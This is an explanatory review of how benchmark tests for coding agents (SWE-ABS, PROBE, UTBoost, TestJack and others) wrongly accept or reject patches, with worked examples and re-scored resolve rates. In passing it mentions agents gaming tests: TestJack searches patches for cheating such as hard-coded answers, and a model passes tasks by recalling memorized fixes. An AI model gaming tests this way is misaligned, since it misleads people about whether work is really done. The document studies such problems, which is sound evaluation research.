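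In SWE-ABS, which Yu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a GPT-5 agent that can run commands gets the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It writes a new test file covering as many unusual cases as it can, then reviews its tests and loosens any that require something the issue doesn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message.

The next step looks for relevant code that the tests never run, using a technique called program slicing. Here is an invented function that contains the corrected line from `page_count`:

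```python
def heading(n_items, per_page, name):
    pages = (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page    # the fix
    text = name.strip()
    if pages > 1:
        text = text + f" ({pages} pages)"
    return text
```

A slice starts at the changed line and follows the data in both directions. It goes back to the inputs `n_items` and `per_page`, and forward to the `if`, the line inside it and the `return`, which all depend on `pages`. It leaves out the line with `name.strip()`, which neither affects `pages` nor depends on it. If the only test has 5 items with 10 per page, the line inside the `if` never runs, and SWE-ABS asks the model for a test that runs it. To keep the slices small, SWE-ABS doesn't follow the data outside the function or class that the fix changed.

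A test with 25 items runs every line of this function but still accepts the wrong formula `n_items // per_page + 1`. The second stage of SWE-ABS targets such cases. For each task, a model writes at most two variants that pass the original tests but are intended to be wrong. SWE-ABS drops any that are unrelated to the issue, labels the rest as wrong or equivalent by the majority vote described earlier, and runs them against the tests from the first stage. If a wrong variant passes, the model gets up to three attempts to write a test that rejects it. If an equivalent variant fails, the tests are too strict and the model relaxes them. Yu and colleagues also checked the results for all 500 tasks by hand and repaired the tests for 53 of them because those tests required details of the reference patch.

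### What SWE-ABS rejected

The new tests from Yu and colleagues rejected 19.78% of the 30 leading agents' previously passing patches in Verified. Resolve rates fell by 14.56 points on average, with drops ranging from 10.6 to 18.4 points. The top-scoring agent, ByteDance's TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, went from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the added ones. Yu and colleagues call these tasks strengthened. One rejected patch was enough for a task to count, so the count grows with the number of attempts, as does the share of tasks with a surviving variant. Tasks had 22 passing patches on average. Among projects with more than two tasks, the share of strengthened tasks ranged from 28% in scikit-learn to 82% in astropy.

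They also tested 29 models that all used the same simple agent. The new tests rejected between 21% and 34% of each model's passing patches, and that share had little relation to how good the model was. The drop in points depended heavily on the original score. Claude Opus 4.5 fell 16.4 points from 74.4%, while Llama 4 Scout fell only 2.4 points from 8.0%, although the new tests rejected a larger share of its passing patches (30%, compared with 22% for Opus).

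To see which parts of SWE-ABS mattered, Yu and colleagues scored the 30 agents with the tests from each stage.

| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| plus tests for code that never ran | 198 | 11.30 points |
| plus tests guided by wrong variants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Asking a strong model for more tests while showing it the reference patch accounts for 71% of the drop. Slicing and coverage added only eight tasks. The wrong variants added 53, but the experiment didn't compare them with a second round of ordinary test writing, so some of those 53 tasks might have come from extra attempts alone.

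Two members of the team also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. The slides for Yu and colleagues' conference talk give different figures from the paper.

| Kind of error | Paper | Slides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 | 46 | A "Save as new" button in Django should require permission to add objects. The patch also requires permission to change them. |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | 29 | Operations on a subclass of SymPy's `Permutation` should return the subclass. The patch corrects the constructor but not an internal helper, which still returns plain permutations. |
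| Wrong type | 7 | 13 | The patch passes on a database password without converting it to text. |
| Boundary case | 6 | 12 | The documentation tool Sphinx should print `A[()]`. The patch prints `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. |
| Off by one | 1 | included above | The code checker pylint should remove one entry from a list of folders. The patch looks one place too far along. |
| Other | 4 | none | |

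At least 11 of the 100 patches changed category between the two versions, unless Yu and colleagues drew a new sample. The slides give a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, well below the 0.92 or more that Li and colleagues reported for sorting their cases. A patch that handles one case and forgets another could reasonably count as either a logic error or an incomplete fix, so the split between those two categories means little. Together, the two categories make up at least three quarters of the errors in both versions.

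### The same tests on SWE-Bench Pro

Yu and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They drew the tasks at random within each programming language, but only from tasks where at least one of 13 agents had a passing patch. In 97 of the 150 tasks (64.7%), the new tests rejected a patch that had passed the original tests. The agents' resolve rates on the sample fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points.

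This drop is larger than it would be on the whole benchmark because the sample excludes tasks that nobody passes, which can't contribute to the drop. If 60% of the public tasks had a passing patch, 16.46 points on the sample would correspond to about 10 points overall. Subtracting 16.46 from an agent's published score would therefore be a mistake.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. They report that 64.7% of tasks in Pro and 50.2% in Verified were strengthened, but these shares are not quite comparable. The Verified figure includes tasks without any passing patch, and if 450 of the 500 had one, the comparable share would be 56%. Pro's share could also be understated, because it had fewer agents and so each task had fewer chances to count. The conclusion still seems right, since nothing in these results suggests that Pro's tests are much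 stronger. In Pro, the share was highest for Python (49 of 65 tasks) and lowest for TypeScript (2 of 11, too few to mean much).

### PROBE: one test for each gap

PROBE writes tests only after it has a surviving variant. It then gives GPT-5-mini the issue, the reference patch, one surviving variant, the existing tests and some other test code from the project as a guide to style. Li and colleagues call the method contrastive because the model has to reason about the difference between two versions of the code. The model first describes what the reference patch is meant to do, then how the variant departs from that, and then why the existing tests don't detect this. It then chooses inputs and writes tests, often several for one variant.

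This produced 1,316 candidate tests. PROBE removed the 23% that its checks flagged as depending on details of the reference patch, leaving 1,014 tests across 211 tasks. In those tasks, the tests now run 51.6% of the lines in the patch region, up from 40.8%, and 51.2% of the branches, up from 41.7%. Nearly half of this code still never runs, so the tests would miss a mistake there. The new tests also check more, averaging 5.2 assertions per task, compared with 2.3 in the developers' tests.

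Li and colleagues then re-scored ten leading agents. The new tests rejected 329 patches, and resolve rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Of the rejected patches, 12 failed only tests from PROBE's fixed operators, and the other 317 failed at least one test based on a language model's variant.

Since the model's answers vary, Li and colleagues ran the test generation and the scoring three times:

| Run | Tests kept | Tasks | Patches rejected | Average drop |
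|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,014 | 211 | 329 | 6.58 points |
| 2 | 1,042 | 214 | 353 | 7.06 points |
| 3 | 973 | 203 | 312 | 6.24 points |

The totals are stable, though the paper doesn't report whether the three runs rejected the same patches.

Two members of the team examined 66 of the rejected patches to see what the new tests had added. In 36 cases, the new test used better-chosen inputs. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, a setting is a fraction of the number of data points, and the result has to be a whole number. With 10 data points, 0.5 gives exactly 5, but 0.27 gives 2.7, which becomes 2 if the program cuts off the decimals and 3 if it rounds. The original test used only fractions that gave whole numbers. In 27 cases, the new test followed the data through several functions, as in django-11276. The last three cases concerned what had happened to an object earlier. The original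 test for django-12965 deletes records through a fresh database query, while the new one uses the query once before deleting, which exposes patches that work only the first time a query is used.

### Why the methods disagree

The table gives each result as the share of passing patches that the new tests rejected. The total of 3,851 passing patches for PROBE's ten agents is calculated from their scores.

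| Method | Model that wrote the tests | Agents | Passing patches | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, original study | GPT-4o | 44, on Lite | about 3,450 | 170 | 4.9% |
| UTBoost, in the SWE-ABS paper | not stated | 30, on Verified | 11,041 | 105 | 1.0% |
| UTBoost, in the PROBE paper | GPT-5-mini | 10, on Verified | 3,851 | 129 | 3.3% |
| PROBE | GPT-5-mini | 10, on Verified | 3,851 | 329 | 8.5% |
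| SWE-ABS | GPT-5 | 30, on Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |

Different agents explain little of this. Five agents appear with all four results in the two papers, so we can compare their drops directly.

| Drop in points on Verified | UTBoost (SWE-ABS paper) | UTBoost (PROBE paper) | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
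| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 1.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 14.6 |

SWE-ABS lowers each of these agents' scores by 1.7 to 2.6 times as many points as PROBE does, so the gap must come from the tests. SWE-ABS changed the verdict on at least one patch in 251 tasks, whereas PROBE has new tests for only 211 tasks. SWE-ABS also used a larger model, but we can't tell how much that matters because nobody has run both methods with the same model. When Yu and colleagues repeated SWE-ABS on 50 tasks with GLM-4.7, an open model, it strengthened 31 tasks, as many as GPT-5 did. The average drop was 15.9 points with GLM-4.7 and 19.4 with GPT-5.

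PROBE keeps a test only if it rejects a surviving variant and accepts rewritten copies of the reference patch. SWE-ABS doesn't require this of its first-stage tests, which alone lowered the agents' scores by 10.34 points, more than all the tests PROBE kept. The looser rules let SWE-ABS find more wrong patches, but they may also let through more tests that reject correct ones. For example, a reader could dispute the rejection of the 25 patches that fail only when a database password is a number.

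The two results for UTBoost are harder to reconcile, since the method has the same name and the agents are the same. The average drop is 0.7 points in the SWE-ABS paper and 2.4 in the PROBE paper, though the 129 rejected patches in the PROBE paper would make it 2.6, so its figures don't quite match. Li and colleagues reran UTBoost from scratch with GPT-5-mini, which is newer than the GPT-4o used in the original study. The SWE-ABS paper reports the same cost per task as the original study, $1.60, which suggests that it used either the original tests or the original model. The original study also had people review every flagged task, and neither later paper mentions doing this. If Li and colleagues skipped the review, some of their extra rejections may be mistakes.

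### Only 14 patches in common

In the same experiment, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129, but only 14 patches were on both lists. If PROBE had picked its 329 patches at random from the 3,851, about 11 of them would also have been on UTBoost's list. Knowing that one method rejected a patch therefore barely helps predict whether the other did.

When two methods find almost entirely different errors, both have probably missed many. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. PROBE found 14 of the 129 wrong patches that UTBoost found, or 11%. If the 329 wrong patches PROBE found were also 11% of the total, there would be 329 × 129 ÷ 14 ≈ 3,030 wrong patches, or 79% of all passing patches.

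That figure is hard to believe. The formula assumes that every wrong patch is equally easy for both methods to find, and that the methods find patches independently of each other. But PROBE looks for behavior close to the reference patch, while UTBoost starts from the issue and the surrounding code. If the two methods have tests for mostly different tasks, they will find few of the same patches, however many errors remain. Agents also tend to make the same mistake on the same task, so the 14 patches that both methods found may come from only a few tasks.

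False rejections also reduce the overlap, because two methods will rarely make the same mistake about the same correct patch. If half the patches on each list are correct and all 14 shared ones are wrong, the formula gives about 760 wrong patches, or 20% of those that passed. So the low overlap is good evidence that both methods miss errors, but a bad basis for estimating how many. Together, the two lists contain 444 patches, or 11.5% of those that passed.

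### TestJack: a separate audit for each patch

UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PROBE all give a task a fixed set of new tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that such tests can catch only the errors that someone anticipated. TestJack instead uses GPT-5.5, working as an agent, to examine each passing patch separately. The model breaks the task description into requirements and checks which of them the original tests and the patch cover. It also examines code in the patch that no test runs and looks for signs of cheating, such as a hard-coded answer. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass with the reference patch and fail with the patch being examined.

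A second agent then decides whether the task description requires the behavior, without using the reference patch as a guide. If the description doesn't mention a requirement and most models miss it, TestJack attributes the failure to the description and does not reject the patch.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Rejected | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
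| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The last three are newer benchmarks that use tests written for them instead of tests from pull requests. Yao and colleagues' overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the patches.

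One of the patches from Pro is for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to store the locations of album artwork in the server's database. The patch, by GPT-5.6 Sol, adds the new field to the program but doesn't create the matching column in the database, so nothing can be stored. The benchmark grades the task with a single test, which checks only that the program finds `cover.jpg` in a folder. Some of the project's older tests fail with this patch because the column doesn't exist, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

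The 7.6% for Verified is well below the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, even though TestJack uses a much newer model and designs its tests for each patch. All 805 of its patches came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which may make fewer mistakes than the agents of 2025. TestJack also requires that the task description ask for the behavior being tested, so it would accept some patches that SWE-ABS rejects. Its rule about requirements that most models miss could be especially lenient here, because with only one model and two attempts per task, any unstated requirement that the model missed both times would count as a fault of the description. The paper explicitly applies this rule only to the three newer benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much it affected the Verified result. Running the SWE-ABS tests on the same 805 patches would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

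Yao and colleagues made that comparison on the three newer benchmarks, using the same model for both methods. SWE-ABS rejected 248 of 2,931 passing patches (8.5%), and TestJack rejected 1,265 (43.2%). Only about 125 patches were rejected by both methods, half of SWE-ABS's total and a tenth of TestJack's. On DeepSWE, at least, tests written in advance seem to miss most of what examining each patch separately can find.

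They also tried a cheaper version, which audits up to three patches per task and runs the resulting tests on the others. It cut the cost by 85%, to about $4,000, and found 72% of the patches that the full audit had rejected. But the full audit had accepted just over half of the 1,863 patches that the cheaper version rejected. In one DeepSWE task, for instance, a monitoring program counts successful checks until a service has recovered, and the description doesn't specify whether the counter should reset to zero before the program reports the recovery. The reference patch reports 0, but all seven passing patches report 2, the number of checks that had just succeeded, and the test rejects them all.

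## When stricter tests reject correct fixes

The re-scoring studies count a patch as wrong if it passes the original tests and fails a new one. But the new tests take their expected results from the reference patch, which usually settles details that the issue left open. A test that enforces one of those details rejects correct patches that handle it differently. Some of the 2,184 patches that SWE-ABS rejected and some of the 329 that PROBE rejected may therefore be correct.

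### Tests that copy the reference patch

Yu and colleagues describe such a test for pytest-7205. Python has a strict mode in which silently converting raw bytes to text is an error. In that mode, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a test parameter made of bytes. The reference patch displays parameters with an existing helper function and cuts the text off at 42 characters instead of the helper's usual 240. The issue doesn't require any particular limit. But one test that SWE-ABS generated checked that the text was at most 42 characters long, so a patch that kept the usual limit would fail this test even though it stopped the crash.

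Because of requirements like this, Yu and colleagues repaired the tests for 53 tasks before computing their final scores. They call 53 out of 500 a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, where a false negative is a correct patch that the tests reject.

As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out, 10.6% is the share of tasks with a problematic new test, which is different from the rate at which the tests reject correct patches:

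*false rejection rate = correct patches rejected ÷ all correct patches*

Suppose that each of the 500 tasks has 20 correct patches, or 10,000 altogether. The false rejection rate is 0.5% if the strict tests reject one correct patch in each of the 53 tasks, and 10.6% if they reject all 20. It is zero if every agent happens to make the same choices as the reference patch. The count of 53 also dates from before Yu and colleagues repaired the tests. The rate for the repaired tests depends on how many strict tests they missed, which nobody has measured.

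The paper gives results with and without the 53 tasks, so we can work out how much they contribute after the repairs.

| Tasks | Number | Strengthened | Patches rejected | Rejected per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repaired tests | 53 | 45 (85%) | 501 | 9.5 |
| All others | 447 | 206 (46%) | 1,683 | 3.8 |

Even after the repairs, the 53 tasks have about 2.5 times as many rejections per task as the others. Some strict checks may remain. These fixes may also involve more decisions, so agents may have made more real mistakes. Someone would have to read the 501 patches to find out. Leaving out all 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%, so most of the SWE-ABS result doesn't depend on them.

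Even if the new tests reject only a small percentage of correct patches, these mistakes can make up a substantial share of all rejections, because there are many more correct patches than wrong ones. If 9,000 of the 11,041 passing patches were correct and the new tests rejected 5% of them, 450 of the 2,184 rejections, or about a fifth, would be mistakes.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* also describes an older study of Java programs that allows a direct estimate. The study ran tests generated from reference patches on 638 patches that people had already labeled. The tests flagged 16 of the 257 patches labeled correct. On inspection, ten of the 16 turned out to be wrong. The other six were false alarms, or 2.4% of the 247 patches that were actually correct. The figure may not carry over to SWE-bench, where issues often leave more behavior unspecified than the small Java bugs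 in that study.

### What PROBE's checks can catch

To catch overly strict tests, Li and colleagues ran each candidate test on rewritten copies of the reference patch and had a language model screen the rest. These checks removed 302 of the 1,316 candidates (23%), possibly including some good tests. One of the eleven kinds of rewriting replaces `x is True` with `x`, which changes the behavior if `x` is the number 1. Unless PROBE applies this rule carefully, a valid test could fail on the rewritten copy.

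The more serious limitation is that a rewritten copy keeps the reference patch's incidental choices. Every rewritten copy of the pytest fix would still cut the text off at 42 characters, so they would all pass the test for that limit. The table shows the same problem for two possible new tests of `page_count`, with 10 items per page.

| Patch | Correct? | 20 items should give 2 | −5 items should give 0 |
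|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | yes | passes | passes |
| Rewritten as `-(-n_items // per_page)` | yes | passes | passes |
| Rounds up, but raises an error for negative numbers | yes | passes | fails |
| `n_items // per_page + 1` | no | fails | passes |

The test with −5 items rejects a correct patch and accepts the incorrect one. Running the test on the rewritten copy doesn't reveal this, because the copy returns 0, just as the reference patch does. We notice the problem only when we run the test on a correct patch that behaves differently from the reference.

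SWE-ABS has the same weakness. It checks for overly strict tests by running them on equivalent variants, which by definition behave like the reference patch. In both systems, only a language model's or a person's judgment can catch a test that enforces an incidental behavior.

Li and colleagues don't report how accurate their model's judgments are, but they examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches by hand. In their results, they write that all 66 were invalid, but they later mention "only one ambiguous rejection" and treat it as a case where a test may have rejected a valid alternative. If one of the 66 was valid, sampling error alone would allow a true share of valid patches of up to about 8%, or roughly 27 of the 329 rejections.

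More importantly, the two reviewers belonged to the team that built PROBE, and they had the reference patch and the failing test in front of them when they judged. When Wang and colleagues judged 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference, they could not decide on 51. PROBE's filters should remove many unclear cases, but a drop in undecided cases from two thirds to almost none suggests that PROBE's reviewers were also more willing to call a patch wrong.

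### A disputed case: django-10973

Yu and colleagues open their paper with django-10973, where SWE-ABS rejected 25 patches for not converting a numeric database password to text. Those patches may be correct, so the rejections are worth checking.

In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring asks Django to start the PostgreSQL command-line program with a newer Python function, `subprocess.run`, and to pass the password in an environment variable. Bowring writes that this "simplifies the code and makes it more reliable". Django's tracker lists the request as cleanup or optimization. The request does not mention passwords that aren't text.

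Before Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, Django escaped special characters in the password with `.replace()` and wrote the result to a temporary file. Calling `.replace()` works on text but raises an error on a number. The merged change removes the temporary file and adds the conversion `str(passwd)`. The developers' tests use only text passwords.

| Password | Old code | Reference patch | Patch without the conversion |
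|---|---|---|---|
| `'secret'` | works | works | works |
| `123456` | error | works | error |

The 25 patches could be considered wrong because environment variables must be text, so code that sets one should ensure that its value is text. Someone could easily leave out the quotation marks around a numeric password in a settings file. Django already converted the port number to text for the same command, and a careful developer might have noticed and done the same for the password. The patches also fail with an error that the reference patch avoids, even though the request was for more reliable code.

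On the other hand, the issue asks for a different way of passing the password, and the patches provide it. Numeric passwords already caused an error before the change, so the patches don't break anything that used to work. The developer added support for numeric passwords as a small new feature, without being asked.

We find the second argument stronger. A correct patch resolves the issue without breaking what worked before, and a patch can do both without the conversion. The 25 patches may have other faults, but on this evidence they were wrongly rejected. Zhang and colleagues' rule for counterexamples would also exclude this test, because the rule requires the old code and the reference patch to give the same result.

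A fair test for this task would check whether a patch still raises an error when the PostgreSQL program fails, as the old code did. The reference patch does, because it calls `subprocess.run` with `check=True`. A patch without that option or an equivalent would ignore the failure.

The 25 patches make up only 1.1% of SWE-ABS's rejections. But Yu and colleagues read the tests for every task and then chose this test as their opening example, so they evidently didn't consider it too strict. Under a stricter reading of the issues, more than 53 tasks might have needed repairs.

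### The original tests reject correct fixes too

A benchmark's original tests can also reject correct fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

| Result | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
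| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total with a serious problem | 82 | 59.4% |

The pylint task whose tests import the unmentioned function `get_annotation` belongs in the first row. The issue, pylint-4551, is a request for pylint's diagram tool to show the types a programmer has declared, for example `a : String`. If a patch doesn't define that function, Python stops with an error before it runs any test in the file, so the failure doesn't show whether the diagrams are right.

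OpenAI's example for the second row is sympy-18199. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task description mentions only one of them, a missing solution when the answer is zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in Verified that OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Overly strict tests can make a model fail, so tasks with such tests will be overrepresented in this sample. If none of the other 362 tasks had a serious problem, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because o3 may consistently pass some tasks with strict tests by making the choices those tests require.

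A model can also pass an overly strict test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django 4.1 had introduced the parameter. Overly strict tests therefore lower scores in general but give an advantage to models that were trained on the original fixes.

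Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every task for overly strict tests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the task description and the tests, but not the reference patch, and had each model rate whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some of these fixes would fail. On held-out tasks with known answers, this method flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with overly strict tests and 4 of the 94 without.

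Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). In django-16667, one of the flagged Verified tasks, a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous number. The tests require the repaired field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

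The four mistaken flags show again why a share of tasks can't be used as a share of patches. In each case, the tests did require something the description didn't specify, such as a particular error message or the order of a list. But nearly all the leading agents had made the expected choice, so the tests rejected few or no patches.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks. They regraded 2,186 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had failed the original tests, and 61% of the patches passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. As a control, they made the model loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed.

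We can use the control for a rough correction. Suppose the looser tests accept every correct patch and 29% of the wrong ones. If a share *c* of the 2,186 patches is correct, then

*c* + 0.29 × (1 − *c*) = 0.61

which gives *c* ≈ 45%, or about 990 correct patches that the original tests rejected. This assumes that all the failed patches in the control were wrong and that loosening had the same effect in both groups. The estimate could be well off, but the original tests clearly reject many correct patches as well as accepting many wrong ones.

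### Checking tests in both directions

A wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test suite is too weak, but a patch that fails shows that the suite is too strict only if someone has established that the patch is correct. This makes weak tests easier to study than overly strict ones, and researchers who only look for weak tests are unlikely to notice when their own tests are too strict.

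*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a check for tests that are too loose or too strict. A language model writes several patches for each task. Some don't fix the issue, and if one of these passes, the tests are too loose. Others fix the issue in a different way from the reference patch, and if one of these fails, the tests are too strict. The patches run through the same grading program that later determines the rewards in training, so the check covers faults in that program too. The weak point is that the check also relies on a model to determine which patches fix the issue.

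An easier check is to require that a new test suite accept the reference patch. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tried this on test suites that language models had written for short programming exercises. Without the check, the suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct solutions. Suites that accepted the reference solution rejected 5% or less, but at most 39% of the suites passed this check.

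SWE-ABS and PROBE already require their tests to pass on the reference patch, and the test for the 42-character limit did. This check works better for short exercises, probably because most inputs have only one right answer, so a test that passes on one correct solution will usually pass on the others. Issues in large projects leave more room for correct fixes to behave differently.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore used several correct patches per task in *TestPrism*. Each of their benchmark's 300 tasks has the reference patch, four other valid patches and five invalid ones. They selected the patches for variety and hid them from the agents writing the tests. A test suite succeeds only if it fails on the original code, accepts all five valid patches and rejects all five invalid ones.

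| Model that wrote the tests | Fails on the old code and accepts the reference | Other valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.7% | 72.7% | 79.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.7% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 23.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.0% | 50.3% | 86.3% | 11.3% |

Of the Claude Fable 5.1 test suites that looked right when judged by the reference patch alone, more than half got at least one other patch wrong. Counting only rejections can make a model's tests look better than they are. GLM 5.3's tests rejected the most invalid patches of the three models, but they also rejected half of the valid alternatives. In *SWEPatchTest*, the agent that was best at rejecting incorrect patches (88.6%) accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones.

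TestPrism can't fully determine which tests are too strict, because it counts a patch as valid if the patch passes the source benchmark's tests. If those tests are weak, some of the "valid" patches are wrong, and a good new test loses credit for rejecting them. Two experts reviewed the source tests and dropped tasks with unresolved problems, which should reduce these errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends collecting several accepted implementations for each issue, with evidence that each is acceptable. It also recommends asking the project's maintainers when an issue leaves a choice open.

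Measuring how often a strengthened benchmark rejects correct patches wouldn't require many patches. If the benchmark accepted all of 60 independently verified correct patches, we could be about 95% confident that its false rejection rate was below 5%. The patches should come from 60 different tasks and include solutions that behave differently from the reference patch wherever the issue allows it. For a limit of 1%, we would need about 300 patches.

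## What engineers find when they read passing patches

Someone usually has to read a patch to establish that it is correct. Several studies measure false acceptances by asking people whether patches that passed the tests are correct. A reader can notice that a fix handles one case but misses another, even if nobody has yet thought of an input that exposes the error. But readers make mistakes. Some studies also asked them about the tests or the style of the code, so the published percentages don't all measure the same thing.

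### Early repair tools that deleted the problem

Before language models, programs that repaired bugs worked largely by trial and error. GenProg, the best known, deleted statements from a buggy program or copied in others from elsewhere in the code, and kept any version that passed the program's tests. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs such as PHP and gzip.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. Most of the patches didn't pass the tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. The group compared the real outputs with the expected ones, then analyzed every remaining patch.

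| Tool | Patches examined | Really pass the tests | Correct | Equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 181 passing patches, 169 (93%) were wrong. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the tool removed the feature. In libtiff, for example, the patches deleted a faulty check against integer overflow. This brought back a security hole from an earlier version, but every test passed because none relied on the check.

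To see how simple a tool could be and still produce passing patches, the group built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali produced passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, results at least as good as those of any of the other tools.

For each wrong patch, Qi and colleagues also wrote a test that exposes its fault, so readers can check their verdicts by running code. When they gave GenProg these tests and ran it again, it found 13 new patches, all wrong. They then added tests against those, and GenProg found no more patches. Their job was easier than that of people reviewing SWE-bench patches, because by their account the correct behavior was clear for every bug.

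Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, checked patches with a second set of tests instead of a human reader. They collected 998 buggy versions of six short programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two test suites, one written by the instructor and one that a tool generated from a correct solution. The repair tools used one suite to produce patches, and the researchers graded the patches with the other. The median GenProg patch passed every test in the first suite and 75% of the tests in the second.

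One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program gave no answer for 2, 0, 1. GenProg, using the generated tests, changed the program to return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first.

| Numbers | Median | Student's program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (GenProg saw this test) | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
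| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patch repairs one case and breaks two that worked. Of the tests GenProg saw, only 2, 0, 1 had a second number smaller than the first, so no test contradicted the new rule. The students' final programs also often failed the held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant.

These results showed early that passing the tests is weak evidence of correctness, but the 93% figure is a poor guide to coding agents. The old tools ran the tests on candidate patches until one passed, so they were likely to find any gap in the tests. An agent on SWE-bench writes its patch without seeing the tests and can work from the issue, which the old tools could not read.

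### Comparing one agent's patches with the reference patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) was the first large reading of this kind for a language-model agent. SWE-agent with GPT-4 had officially resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, and according to the logs, 251 of its patches for those tasks had passed every test. Three members of the team independently compared each of the 251 with the reference patch and the issue, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

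| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changes different files or functions from the reference patch | 9 | 3.59% |
| Issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference patch | 15 | 5.98% |

The first three rows add up to 78 patches, or 31.08%, which the paper attributes to weak tests. For the 82 patches in the fourth row, the question is instead whether the agent solved the problem or copied the answer. A copied fix can be correct, so these patches can't be used to judge the tests.

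The paper nevertheless combines the two groups when it reports that the agent's resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. The counts show where those 8.5 points come from:

- 3.6 points are the 82 patches with a leaked solution;
- 3.4 points are the 78 patches attributed to weak tests;
- 1.5 points are the 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that they had passed.

Anyone who cites the whole drop as the effect of weak tests therefore overstates that effect by a factor of 2.5.

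Aleithan's master's thesis (2025) covers the same 251 patches and lowers the share attributed to weak tests from 31.08% to 24.70%, or 62 patches. It counts 14 more patches as correct and two more as leaked solutions. For the agent's 112 passing patches in SWE-bench Verified, the share attributed to weak tests fell from 22.3% to 16.96%. The patches and the tests had not changed, so a fifth of the original weak-test count depended on how the readers classified the patches.

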